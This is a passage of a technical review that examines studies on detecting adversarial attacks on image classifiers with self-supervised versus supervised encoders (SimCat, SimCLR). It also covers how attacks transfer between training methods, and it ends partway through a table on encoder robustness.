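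Moayeri and Feizi used the strongest of three settings for the ImageNet attacks, and the changes were often noticeable. At this setting, people who saw the original and the attacked image in succession judged them different in 25% to 75% of pairs, depending on the attack. They also judged 4.1% of identical pairs different.

### The scores

Moayeri and Feizi report SimCat's accuracy and its lead over the supervised baseline. Subtracting the lead from SimCat's accuracy gives the baseline's. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with SimCLR features, then with supervised features. Random guessing would give 50% for detection, 50% for distinguishing between two attacks and 12.5% for identifying which of eight attacks was used.

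| Examples per attack | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, detect PGD-$L_2$ | 63.3 / 54.5 | 71.9 / 60.4 | 75.0 / 63.1 | 81.7 / 68.6 | 85.7 / 73.7 | – |
| SVHN, detect PGD-$L_\infty$ | 77.3 / 62.3 | 82.5 / 68.6 | 88.5 / 74.5 | 92.4 / 82.5 | 94.2 / 85.8 | – |
| SVHN, tell the two apart | 60.6 / 51.7 | 64.1 / 51.3 | 70.9 / 54.6 | 77.1 / 56.1 | 81.5 / 61.9 | – |
| ImageNet, detect eight attacks | – | 68.5 / 62.1 | 71.5 / 64.1 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 76.5 / 71.2 | 79.2 / 74.8 |
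| ImageNet, name the attack | – | 27.1 / 19.4 | 32.8 / 22.6 | 40.7 / 28.9 | 48.9 / 36.1 | 58.1 / 42.8 |

The SimCLR features lead in all 25 comparisons, and they can match supervised features with fewer training examples. On SVHN, five examples of PGD-$L_\infty$ with SimCLR features give the same accuracy as 25 with supervised features. On ImageNet, ten examples per attack with SimCLR features (71.5%) do about as well as 50 with supervised features (71.2%).

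The gap shrinks with more training data on two of the three detection tasks. It falls from 15.0 points to 8.4 for PGD-$L_\infty$ on SVHN, and from 6.4 to 4.4 on ImageNet after a small rise. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the supervised features get no closer in relative error. With five examples of PGD-$L_\infty$, the SimCLR detector makes 56% as many errors as the supervised one, and with 50 examples it makes 41% as many. On ImageNet the ratio is 83% at both five and 100 examples.

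Self-supervised features usually have a larger lead in naming attacks than in detecting them. On ImageNet with 100 examples, the lead is 15.3 points for naming and 4.4 for detection, and on SVHN it reaches 21.0 points. Moayeri and Feizi infer that self-supervised features are more sensitive to the differences between attacks. Statistical profiles of a network's latent features can also be used to tell attacks apart. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, 2021) reports close to 93% accuracy with them on several attack types on CIFAR-10. The datasets and attacks differ, so we can't tell from this figure which method is better.

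These accuracies are for a single threshold and equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with no false-positive rates or AUCs reported. If the errors fall evenly on both groups, the best ImageNet detector wrongly flags about one in five clean images, which would make it unusable in most deployed systems. All the scores are for attackers unaware of the detector, and accuracy drops sharply against attacks designed to evade SimCat.

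Moayeri and Feizi's abstract gives SimCat's accuracy on SVHN with five pairs of PGD-$L_\infty$ images as "over 85%", but their table gives 82.5%. The abstract's figure may come from an earlier round of experiments, since Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Supplementary Materials*, also mention an "original baseline (trained from scratch)" that is missing from the final results. The leads in the main table average to the values that the supplement lists for the pretrained baseline, so the supervised scores above are for the pretrained network.

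### Letting the supervised encoder adapt

The supplement adds a second supervised baseline, in which Moayeri and Feizi continued to train the whole ResNet-50 on the clean and attacked images instead of freezing it. On ImageNet, this closes much of the gap. With five examples per attack, the fine-tuned network detects attacks with 67.8% accuracy, against 68.5% for SimCat, a difference too small to mean much over ten random draws. With 100 examples, the scores are 76.4% and 79.2%. When the task is to identify which attack was used, the fine-tuned network overtakes SimCat at 50 examples and stays ahead at 100, with 60.0% against 58.1%.

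Moayeri and Feizi did not fine-tune SimCLR, so this comparison lets only the supervised encoder adapt. Still, a network that starts from supervised weights can learn to separate attacked images from clean ones on ImageNet about as well as a linear detector can with SimCLR features, using the same few examples. The main result therefore shows a shortfall only in what a linear detector can use from the supervised network's last layer of features.

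On SVHN, fine-tuning helped much less reliably. With two examples of PGD-$L_\infty$, the fine-tuned network scored 52.2%, worse than the frozen one, but with 50 it scored 92.2%, close to SimCat's 94.2%. For PGD-$L_2$, its accuracy fell from 74.1% with 25 examples to 66.5% with 50. Moayeri and Feizi attribute such drops to overfitting, but overfitting normally eases with more data. Their training settings may have suited some dataset sizes better than others. They had no spare images for choosing when to stop training, so they averaged the test accuracy over the last ten of 50 passes through the data.

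### Attacks missing from the training data

Moayeri and Feizi ran two experiments to test whether SimCat detects attacks it was not trained on. In one, they trained a detector on 100 examples of a single attack and measured its average accuracy on the other seven. Training on LPA gave the best result, 69.2%, and training on PGD-$L_2$, PPGD or PGD-$L_\infty$ gave around 68%. Training on the JPEG attack gave 50.2%, about chance.

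In the other experiment, the detector was trained on seven attacks and tested on the eighth. With 20 examples of each training attack, its average accuracy was 71.1%.

| Attack left out of training | Accuracy, 5 examples of each other attack | Accuracy, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LPA | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| JPEG | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| PGD-$L_\infty$ | 70.7 | 76.6 |
| ReColorAdv | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| PGD-$L_2$ | 66.4 | 71.1 |
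| PPGD | 65.6 | 69.0 |
| StAdv | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 51.5 | 51.1 |

For some attacks, detection transfers in only one direction. A detector trained on the other attacks detects the JPEG attack well, but one trained on the JPEG attack detects none of the others. Conversely, a detector trained only on Carlini–Wagner scores 62.2% on the other attacks, but one trained on the others fails to detect Carlini–Wagner, even with four times as much training data.

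The source of the images may explain the Carlini–Wagner failure better than the attack's method does. Laidlaw and colleagues made each of their seven sets against a classifier they had hardened by training it on that attack. Moayeri and Feizi made the Carlini–Wagner images separately, from other photographs, and do not mention hardening. The detector could have learned to recognize attacks on hardened classifiers, in which case it would also miss many attacks on ordinary classifiers. Repeating the test with PGD images made against an ordinary ImageNet classifier would show whether it did.

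Neither transfer experiment tested supervised features. The experiments show that SimCLR features allow moderate transfer between attacks, but they provide no evidence that supervised features would allow less.

### Does human perception explain the advantage?

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because attacks that are more visible to people tend to move its features further. They used the human ratings of Laidlaw and colleagues, who showed participants two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the images were the same. An attack's perceptibility is the share of "different" answers. Across 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at three strengths, perceptibility correlates at $r=0.854$ with the distance between the SimCLR features of the original and the attacked image. Without the recolouring attacks, $r$ rises to 0.892. SimCLR's training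 includes random colour shifts that the network learns to ignore, so recolouring an image moves its features less than other equally visible attacks do.

Supervised features match the same human ratings even better. Laidlaw and colleagues measured them with LPIPS, a distance that compares a classifier's activations at every layer:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\psi(x_1)-\psi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Here $\psi(x)$ joins the activations of all the layers into one vector, after rescaling them so that large layers don't dominate. The correlation with perceptibility was 0.94 for AlexNet, an early image classifier, when trained on ImageNet labels, and slightly lower for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Even a network with random weights gave a higher correlation than pixel distance did.

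Moayeri and Feizi acknowledge that LPIPS and pixel distance both correlate with the ratings about as well as SimCLR distance does. They prefer SimCLR because it uses only 2,048 numbers per image, while LPIPS on AlexNet uses more than 500,000. But their supervised baseline also uses 2,048, and they do not report the correlation for its features, which they would need to support their explanation. That correlation could be lower than the ones for LPIPS, since LPIPS uses every layer and the baseline uses only the last layer before the class outputs.

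They also point out that SimCLR distances are similar for very different kinds of attack, whereas pixel distances vary widely. This similarity should help a detector transfer between attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same with LPIPS distances, so the similarity does not distinguish self-supervised features from supervised ones either.

A closer match to human perception would not explain better detection in any case, because a linear detector depends on the direction in which features move as well as on the distance. Let $m$ be the average movement that an attack causes, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features, which for simplicity is the same for clean and attacked images. If the detector's scores follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold lies midway between the two groups, the accuracy is

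$$G\!\left(\frac{w^\top m}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best choice of weights is $w\propto\Sigma^{-1}m$.

Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the attack moves each image's features by 2 units. If the features of all images move in the same direction, the accuracy is $G(1)$, or 84%. If each image's features move in their own random direction among 2,048 dimensions, the typical movement along any fixed direction is $2/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.04$. The movements nearly cancel in $m$, and accuracy falls to about 50%. In both cases, the average distance between the features of the original and attacked images, which Moayeri and Feizi correlated with perceptibility, is 2.

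A close match to human perception would even make subtle attacks harder for a trace detector to catch, since the encoder would hardly respond to changes that people cannot see.

SimCat's own results do not fit the explanation well either. Recolouring is the attack whose visibility SimCLR distance underestimates, yet the detector trained on the other seven attacks caught it with above-average accuracy. Across the seven attacks that have human ratings, the correlation between perceptibility and the 20-example accuracies in the table above is about 0.37. With so few attacks, a real relationship is still possible, but this is weak evidence for one.

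### Other differences between the two encoders

A simpler explanation is that supervised training discards information that SimCLR keeps. Because SimCLR is trained to distinguish images of the same class, faint patterns added by an attack might be more likely to remain in its features. The success of fine-tuning on ImageNet is compatible with this, since fine-tuning lets the supervised network recover such information from its earlier layers.

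If this is right, the choice of layer could matter as much as the labels. SimCLR training places a small extra network between the features and the contrastive loss, and developers discard it afterwards. SimCat's features come from before this network, while the supervised features feed directly into the classifier's last layer, where the pressure to discard detail is strongest. Moayeri and Feizi did not try earlier supervised layers, which had often worked better against DeepFool for Lee and colleagues.

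The encoders' training also differed in ways unrelated to labels. Moayeri and Feizi used a SimCLR network that had already been trained for 800 passes through ImageNet in batches of 4,096 images. They describe the supervised network's training only as standard, without giving its length or its image alterations. Both could matter, since Chen (2020), who introduced SimCLR, calls the combination of image alterations critical and reports that contrastive learning gains more than supervised learning from large batches and long training. Moayeri and Feizi could have separated these effects from the effect of labels by training a supervised network with SimCLR's alterations for as many passes.

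The detector also differs slightly between the two encoders, because the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the features. If one encoder's features are twice as large as another's, the detector can produce the same scores with weights half as large, and the penalty on those weights falls to a quarter. With ten training images and 2,048 weights, many detectors fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty largely determines which one training selects. Moayeri and Feizi used $\lambda=1$ for both encoders and describe no rescaling of the features. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each encoder might therefore widen or narrow the gap.

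Seven of the eight ImageNet attacks targeted a hardened classifier trained on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their target was not the supervised baseline. Moayeri and Feizi do not name the target for the Carlini–Wagner and SVHN attacks. The Carlini–Wagner target could have been the baseline, but the SVHN target must have been a different network or a modified copy, because the baseline has no digit classes. On most of the ImageNet data, then, the experiment compares two encoders that the attacks did not target, and the supervised one lacks the advantage it would have as part of the attacked classifier.

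PPGD and LPA may even have put the supervised features at a disadvantage. Both attacks kept the image within a set LPIPS distance of the original, and Laidlaw and colleagues computed that distance with AlexNet, a supervised network. If a supervised ResNet-50 responds to images much as AlexNet does, these attacks would also have limited how much its features changed. Separate supervised scores for each attack would show whether this happened, but Moayeri and Feizi report only the combined result.

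Some of the ImageNet images may not be adversarial examples. Against the hardened classifiers, the success rate at the strongest setting ranged from 44% for the JPEG attack to 100% for LPA, and Laidlaw and colleagues mention no step that removed failed attempts. Moayeri and Feizi also did not include images with harmless random noise, which Ma and colleagues had included when they tested LID. A detector could therefore score well on SimCat's test just by detecting altered pixels, and SimCLR's lead might reflect greater sensitivity to image noise in general.

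Moayeri and Feizi attacked the SimCLR encoder itself in a separate experiment on data poisoning. In this kind of attack, the attacker alters training images so that the trained classifier misclassifies a chosen test image. They built the altered images to exploit SimCLR features, then fitted SimCat on ten examples of each type of attack. Its accuracy was 85.3% and 84.1% on two attacks that surround the chosen image in feature space, but only 64.5% on five types at once. The hardest type, feature collision, aims to give the altered image the same features as the chosen one. Leaving it out raised the accuracy to 70.5%. SimCLR features are therefore much less useful for detection when an attack controls them. The experiment did not test supervised features for comparison.

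Because the comparison uses only one encoder of each kind, it cannot separate the effect of self-supervised training in general from that of this particular SimCLR network. Çağatan and colleagues attacked a range of self-supervised ResNets in 2025 and found that MoCoV3 consistently lost less accuracy than the others. The differences largely persisted when they put a new linear classifier on the frozen features, as SimCat does. They measured how well classifiers withstand attacks, not how well detectors find them, but the differences suggest that Moayeri and Feizi could have found a noticeably different gap with another self-supervised encoder. Sehwag and colleagues did train both of their networks for equally long, but they tested them on outliers, not attacks.

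## Do attacks on supervised classifiers carry over to self-supervised encoders?

An attack made for one classifier may also disturb the features of a separate encoder. If it does, a trace detector can look for the disturbance. If it mostly does not, the encoder can provide an independent answer for a disagreement detector. The outcome depends partly on whether attacks exploit properties of the images themselves or of the way a particular network learned from them.

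### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from faint patterns in the images that predict the class well but mean nothing to people. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails. An attacker can then swap the faint patterns of one class for those of another without visibly changing the picture.

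Their definitions cover two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, with mean zero and variance one over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make to each image:

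$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition for every $\gamma\ge0$ is non-robust.

If an attacker can change every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, they can lower $y\,f(x)$ for a linear feature $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the feature has a usefulness of 0.5 and that product is 0.2, it keeps a usefulness of 0.3 and is robust. If the product is 0.8, its usefulness falls to −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong class under attack. A pattern spread over thousands of pixels can have a large $\|w\|_1$ even if each weight is small.

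Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. New classifiers trained on these images still recognised ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 63.3% when the targets were random and 43.7% when every image of a class had the same wrong target, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%. The fixed-target results are more convincing despite the lower accuracy, because the visible content of those training images was consistently paired with the wrong class, so learning from it could only reduce accuracy on the test images.

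The theory also explains why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that manipulates those features in one network manipulates them in the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

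The theory seems to predict that attacks will carry over to self-supervised encoders, because they learn from the same photographs, but every network in these experiments learned from labels. The theory also doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features and do not transfer. The cause of adversarial examples is also still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

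### Learning non-robust features without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to training methods that do not use labels. They built their datasets with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. Let $g$ be the encoder inside a trained classifier. For each training image $x$, the procedure starts from an unrelated image and changes its pixels to minimise

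$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The result, $x_r$, gets the label of $x$. For the non-robust dataset, $g$ came from an ordinary classifier and the change was at most 0.5 in $L_2$. These images still look like the unrelated starting image, but the classifier's features for them match its features for $x$. For the robust dataset, $g$ came from a classifier hardened by training on attacked images, and the size of the change was not limited. Features of a hardened classifier correspond to things people can see, so these images contain recognisable content from $x$.

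Li and colleagues then trained four kinds of encoder on each dataset: a supervised ResNet, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and a diffusion model (DDPM), which learns to remove noise from images. They fitted a linear head to each encoder using the dataset's labels and measured accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives this accuracy divided by that of the same method trained on the original images, a ratio they call relative usefulness.

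| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MAE | DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, supervised training gets more from the non-robust images than from the robust ones, while all three self-supervised methods get much less. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images are almost useless for training without labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

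However, the test puts self-supervised methods at a disadvantage. In a non-robust image, the visible content is unrelated to the label. Supervised training uses the label to find the faint pattern that predicts it. SimCLR only has to match two views of the same image, which it can do from the visible content. A low score may therefore mean that SimCLR's training didn't require it to learn the faint pattern, and it doesn't establish how an encoder trained on ordinary photographs would respond to an attack.

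Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this accounts for part of the gap. They made non-robust CIFAR-10 images with a SimCLR encoder, again starting from unrelated photographs, and trained new encoders on them. A new SimCLR encoder reached 41.8% accuracy. The 0.433 in the table would correspond to about 34% if SimCLR's normal accuracy is 78.5%, the clean accuracy that Li and colleagues report in a separate test of contrastive attacks. On that assumption, SimCLR's accuracy was only about eight points lower when it learned from a supervised classifier's faint patterns than when it learned from another SimCLR encoder's.

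Stronger evidence for a difference comes from images that started as random noise, so they had no visible content to compete with the patterns added to them. On patterns taken from SimCLR, a new SimCLR encoder reached 60.0%, while supervised training reached only 18.7% even though it had the labels. Guessing gives 10%. This supports the claim that the two methods rely on different patterns, but it tests SimCLR's patterns on supervised networks, and a detector depends on the reverse case.

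### Robust features do not make robust encoders

Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training on robust images produces a fairly robust classifier. If self-supervised encoders could gain robustness in the same way, they would provide a reliable second check. Li and colleagues tested whether they can, using CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, and robust images made with either a hardened supervised encoder or a hardened contrastive one. The weakest of the four training methods kept 0.23% accuracy when trained on images from the supervised encoder and 1.16% on images from the contrastive encoder. Supervised training did little better, at 3.5% and 2.2%.

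The paper's conference version concludes that the extracted robust features are not robust under any training method, including supervised training. A later version limits this claim to training methods other than the one that produced the features. In one of its tests, a supervised classifier trained on images from a source model trained to resist $L_2$ attacks kept 12.4% accuracy under the same AutoAttack budget.

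These attacks targeted the encoders directly. An encoder can fail such a test completely and still resist an attack made for another network.

### Two studies that attacked each encoder separately

Two other studies seem to show that self-supervised encoders resist attacks made for supervised ones, but neither moved an attack between encoders.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion models to generate images from an encoder's features. Whatever stays the same across several images generated from the same features must be present in those features, and whatever varies is probably missing. They fitted a linear classifier to each encoder, used it to make FGSM attacks on that encoder with "lion" as the target class, and then generated images from the attacked features.

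Attacking a photograph of a dog through the supervised encoder turned the generated animal into a lion, even at strengths that left the photograph looking unchanged. When SimCLR and SwAV were attacked through their own classifiers, the generated animal remained a dog, sometimes of another breed, until the attack was visible in the photograph. The result therefore concerns how easily an attacker can change each encoder's features directly. It is only a visual demonstration with a weak, single-step attack.

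The same method does support the suggestion, from the comparison of SimCat with supervised features, that self-supervised encoders keep detail that supervised ones discard. Bordes and colleagues found that the self-supervised features retained much more about the background and the style of the object. They also re-encoded the generated images and ranked photographs by how close their features were to those of each generated image. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for the supervised encoder, where 1 is the closest match. The richer features might also preserve small changes to the pixels, but this experiment doesn't test that.

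Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training*, compared nearest-neighbour classification on self-supervised and supervised features. They trained AMDIM, a self-supervised network that learns to share information between views of an image, and a supervised version of it. They classified each image using the labels of its 75 nearest training images in feature space. Their attack used full knowledge of the encoder to push an image's features towards those of 300 training images from another class. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images per model, using 10 steps at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) or 20 steps at 0.06.

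| Dataset and encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.03 | Accuracy at 0.06 | Mean $L_2$ change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, supervised | 92.0% | 18.7% | 15.4% | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised | 84.6% | 51.9% | 27.7% | 0.667 |
| STL-10, supervised | 75.4% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 0.970 |
| STL-10, self-supervised | 86.1% | 54.9% | 44.7% | 1.591 |

The last column comes from a separate attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because on STL-10 the self-supervised encoder could also learn from 100,000 unlabelled images, while the supervised encoder had only 5,000 labelled ones.

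A disagreement detector could use a nearest-neighbour vote of this kind as its second prediction. Chen and colleagues found that self-supervised features made the vote harder to corrupt with direct attacks. An attack made for a different classifier would probably do less damage, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much less for either encoder. Their attacks were also short, and Li and colleagues found almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack.

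### Attacks that raise a self-supervised loss

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict the claim that attacks don't carry over from one training method to another. Mao and colleagues report that attacks on a classifier also disrupt self-supervised contrastive learning, which the attacker doesn't target. They make several randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image, then compute a contrastive loss that treats copies of the same image as positives and copies of other images as negatives. This loss is higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

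Mao and colleagues compute their contrastive features from the attacked classifier. They take its features just before the last layer and pass them through a small two-layer network, which they trained with the contrastive loss on clean images. In effect, they put a self-supervised head on a supervised encoder. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), a later re-evaluation of the method, also describes it as using the classifier's intermediate activations.

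A successful attack must change the supervised features, so it will often also change a loss computed from them. The finding is therefore compatible with attacks that barely affect a separate self-supervised encoder.

Li and colleagues used nearly the same setup as Mao and colleagues but describe the result quite differently. They also put a contrastive head on a fixed supervised encoder, then attacked the classification loss with AutoAttack, and found that raising the classification loss had only a limited effect on the contrastive loss. The two results are hard to reconcile at first.

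The two results may differ mainly in their point of comparison. Li and colleagues compare the rise in contrastive loss from a classification attack with the much larger rise from attacking that loss directly, while Mao and colleagues compare attacked images with clean ones. Suppose clean images have an average loss of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a classification attack raises it to 1.4, and a direct attack raises it to 6. The rise from the classification attack is small compared with the rise from the direct attack, but it is still four standard deviations, which is enough for a trace detector to pick up. The classifiers may matter too. Mao and colleagues tested their method on hardened classifiers, and attacks that succeed on these may change the image differently from attacks on ordinary classifiers.

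Mao and colleagues used the contrastive loss to repair images rather than detect attacks. Before classifying an image, they adjusted its pixels over 40 steps to lower the loss. This raised the accuracy of one hardened CIFAR-10 classifier under 50-step PGD from 62.3% to 64.6%. When the repair returned an image to its original class, it also moved the image's features closer to those of the clean image, by about 10% on average. The contrastive loss evidently captures part of the damage, but these figures do not measure how well it would separate attacked images from clean ones.

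### Small changes can serve both kinds of detector

An attack on one classifier can shift a separate encoder's features without changing the prediction made from them. In the two-class example from the Mahalanobis detector, class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (6, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Here, these are the features of a separate self-supervised encoder whose head places the boundary halfway, at 3. An attack makes the target classifier predict B and moves the self-supervised features from (0, 0) to (1, 1.5). The head still predicts A, so a disagreement detector raises an alarm. The squared Mahalanobis distance to A is $1/4+2.25/0.25=9.25$, above the threshold of 5.99, so a trace detector raises one too.

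Disagreement depends on how far the features move towards the boundary, while trace depends on how far they move in directions where clean images hardly vary. The two detectors therefore don't always need opposite properties.

SimCat's results suggest that some trace of an attack often survives in a separate encoder, since most of the ImageNet attacks in its test targeted other networks. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, which would not reveal such a trace because accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary.

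### Would any second network do?

A self-supervised encoder used for detection differs from the attacked classifier in its training method, but it is also a separate network, and any second network may resist an attack made for the first. Researchers can attribute that resistance to self-supervision only if they also test a separate supervised encoder and it does worse.

Moayeri and Feizi's ImageNet comparison comes close to this control for detection by trace. With 100 examples per attack, SimCLR features beat guessing by 29.2 points and supervised features beat it by 24.8, so most of the benefit came from using a pretrained encoder of either kind.

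Let $t$ be the share of successful attacks on which a second encoder gives the same wrong label as the attacked classifier. A detector that flags every disagreement between the two catches the other $1-t$. Suppose $t$ is 10% for a self-supervised encoder, so the detector catches 90% of successful attacks. If $t$ is 30% for a separate supervised network, using that network instead would catch 70%, so at most 20 percentage points of the detection rate could be due to self-supervision. If $t$ is also 10% for the supervised network, both detectors catch the same share and self-supervision provides no gain.

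Li and colleagues made adversarial examples against each of six CIFAR-10 encoders, using the same cross-entropy loss, and tested them on all six. Three encoders were supervised networks with different architectures (a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network), and three were self-supervised encoders (SimCLR, MAE and DDPM) with linear heads. The adversarial examples transferred well between the supervised networks but poorly between training methods, even when the supervised and SimCLR encoders were both ResNets. A self-supervised encoder was therefore a better safeguard against transferred attacks than a second supervised network with a different architecture.

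This is the most direct evidence that self-supervision helps detection by disagreement, but it does not isolate the effect of labels. The supervised networks trained for 50 passes through the data, while SimCLR and MAE trained for 2,000 and DDPM for 1,000. SimCLR also used heavier image augmentation. The three supervised networks shared a training recipe as well as labels, and either could explain why attacks transferred easily between them. Testing a contrastive encoder that treats images of the same class as positives, like the one Sehwag and colleagues trained for outlier detection, would help separate the effect of labels from that of the recipe. If attacks on an ordinary classifier transferred to it as poorly as to SimCLR, the recipe would be the likelier cause.

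Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that details of the loss affect transfer. They attacked the contrastive loss and measured the effect on classification accuracy, which was 78.5% without an attack. Attacking the full contrastive loss, with its usual image alterations and extra network, lowered accuracy only to 70.3%. Without the alterations and extra network, the attack lowered it to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the features as far as possible from their original position lowered it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap between training methods is "not absolute" and that removing the differences between them improves transfer.

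The transfer experiment also measured accuracy, which doesn't show how often the networks chose the same wrong label. An attack that makes the second encoder choose a different wrong class lowers that encoder's accuracy but still causes a disagreement, so the supervised networks might catch more attacks than their accuracy suggests. Comparing the encoders as detectors would require setting the same false-positive rate for each and counting the attacks they catch.

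## How easily each kind of encoder is itself perturbed

In the transfer experiments, the attacker ignored the second encoder, but an attacker who has a copy of it can compute gradients through it and attack it directly. Two studies disagree about which kind of encoder better withstands direct attacks. Gupta and colleagues found contrastive self-supervised encoders more fragile than supervised ones, while Çağatan and colleagues report that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust. Where both studies tested the same encoder with the same single-step attack, their numbers are nearly identical, so most of the disagreement comes from the choice of encoders and attacks.

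### The uniformity argument

SimCLR treats other images of the same class as negatives, which Gupta and colleagues call false negatives. They argue that pushing these apart spreads individual images evenly over the feature space, which leaves the classes loosely separated and therefore easier to attack. Only the claim about even spreading has been proved.

SimCLR scales each representation $f(x)$ to length 1 before computing the loss, so all representations lie on a sphere and their similarity is an inner product. As the number $K$ of negatives grows, the sum over them in the denominator of the InfoNCE loss swamps the positive's term and approaches $K$ times its average. Apart from the constant $\log K$, the average loss over images $x$, their other views $x^+$ and their negatives $x^-$ becomes

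$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\Big].$$

The left-hand term rewards alignment, which means giving two views of one image similar representations. The right-hand term rewards uniformity, which means spreading the representations evenly over the sphere. Suppose $\tau=0.5$ and the images form two tight clusters at opposite poles. Half of all similarities are then 1 and half are −1, so the uniformity term is $\log\frac{e^2+e^{-2}}{2}\approx1.32$. If the images are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all similarities are close to 0, and the uniformity term is also close to 0. Training therefore favours the even spread. Gupta and colleagues take this result from Wang and Isola (2020).

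About one in ten negatives is false with ten equally common classes, and about one in 1,000 on ImageNet. These false negatives can still matter because the exponential gives similar pairs much more weight. At $\tau=0.1$, a negative with similarity 0.8 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with similarity 0.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of negative examples. It also applies to the output of SimCLR's projection head, an extra network that developers discard after training, so the features a detector uses may not be evenly spread.

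Gupta and colleagues support the claim about loose classes with a rough geometric estimate. They divide the sphere's area among $C$ classes and, for self-supervised training, among $N$ images. Dividing the area per class by the area per image gives $N/C$ as the ratio of between-class to within-class distance. For supervised training the ratio grows without limit, because images of a class keep moving closer together. The estimate treats areas as distances and uses the spacing between neighbouring images in place of the average distance within a class. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, it predicts a self-supervised ratio of 5,000.

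The measured ratio was 1.19 for a self-supervised contrastive encoder and 1.98 for a supervised contrastive one. The estimated ratios are in the right order but far from the measured values, so the measurement is the main evidence for this claim.

Gupta and colleagues describe the final claim, that looser classes are easier to attack, as intuitive. But ease of attack also depends on how far the features move when the pixels change. If a pixel change of size $\|\delta\|$ moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the nearest class boundary is at distance $m$ in feature space, an attacker needs a pixel change of at least $m/L$. An encoder with $m=2$ and $L=10$ is guaranteed safe against pixel changes smaller than 0.2, while one with $m=1$ and $L=4$ is guaranteed safe against changes smaller than 0.25, despite its narrower margin.

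Çağatan and colleagues measured between-class and within-class distances in the CIFAR-10 features of their eight encoders and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. Eight encoders are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result suggests that class separation alone does not predict robustness well.

### Matched encoders on CIFAR

The best evidence for greater fragility comes from encoders that Gupta and colleagues trained themselves. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 passes through the data and averaged the results over five runs. The image alterations were the same except that ordinary supervised training used weaker colour changes. One encoder used labels with cross-entropy, another used labels with a contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as positives, and SimCLR used the contrastive loss without labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

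| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
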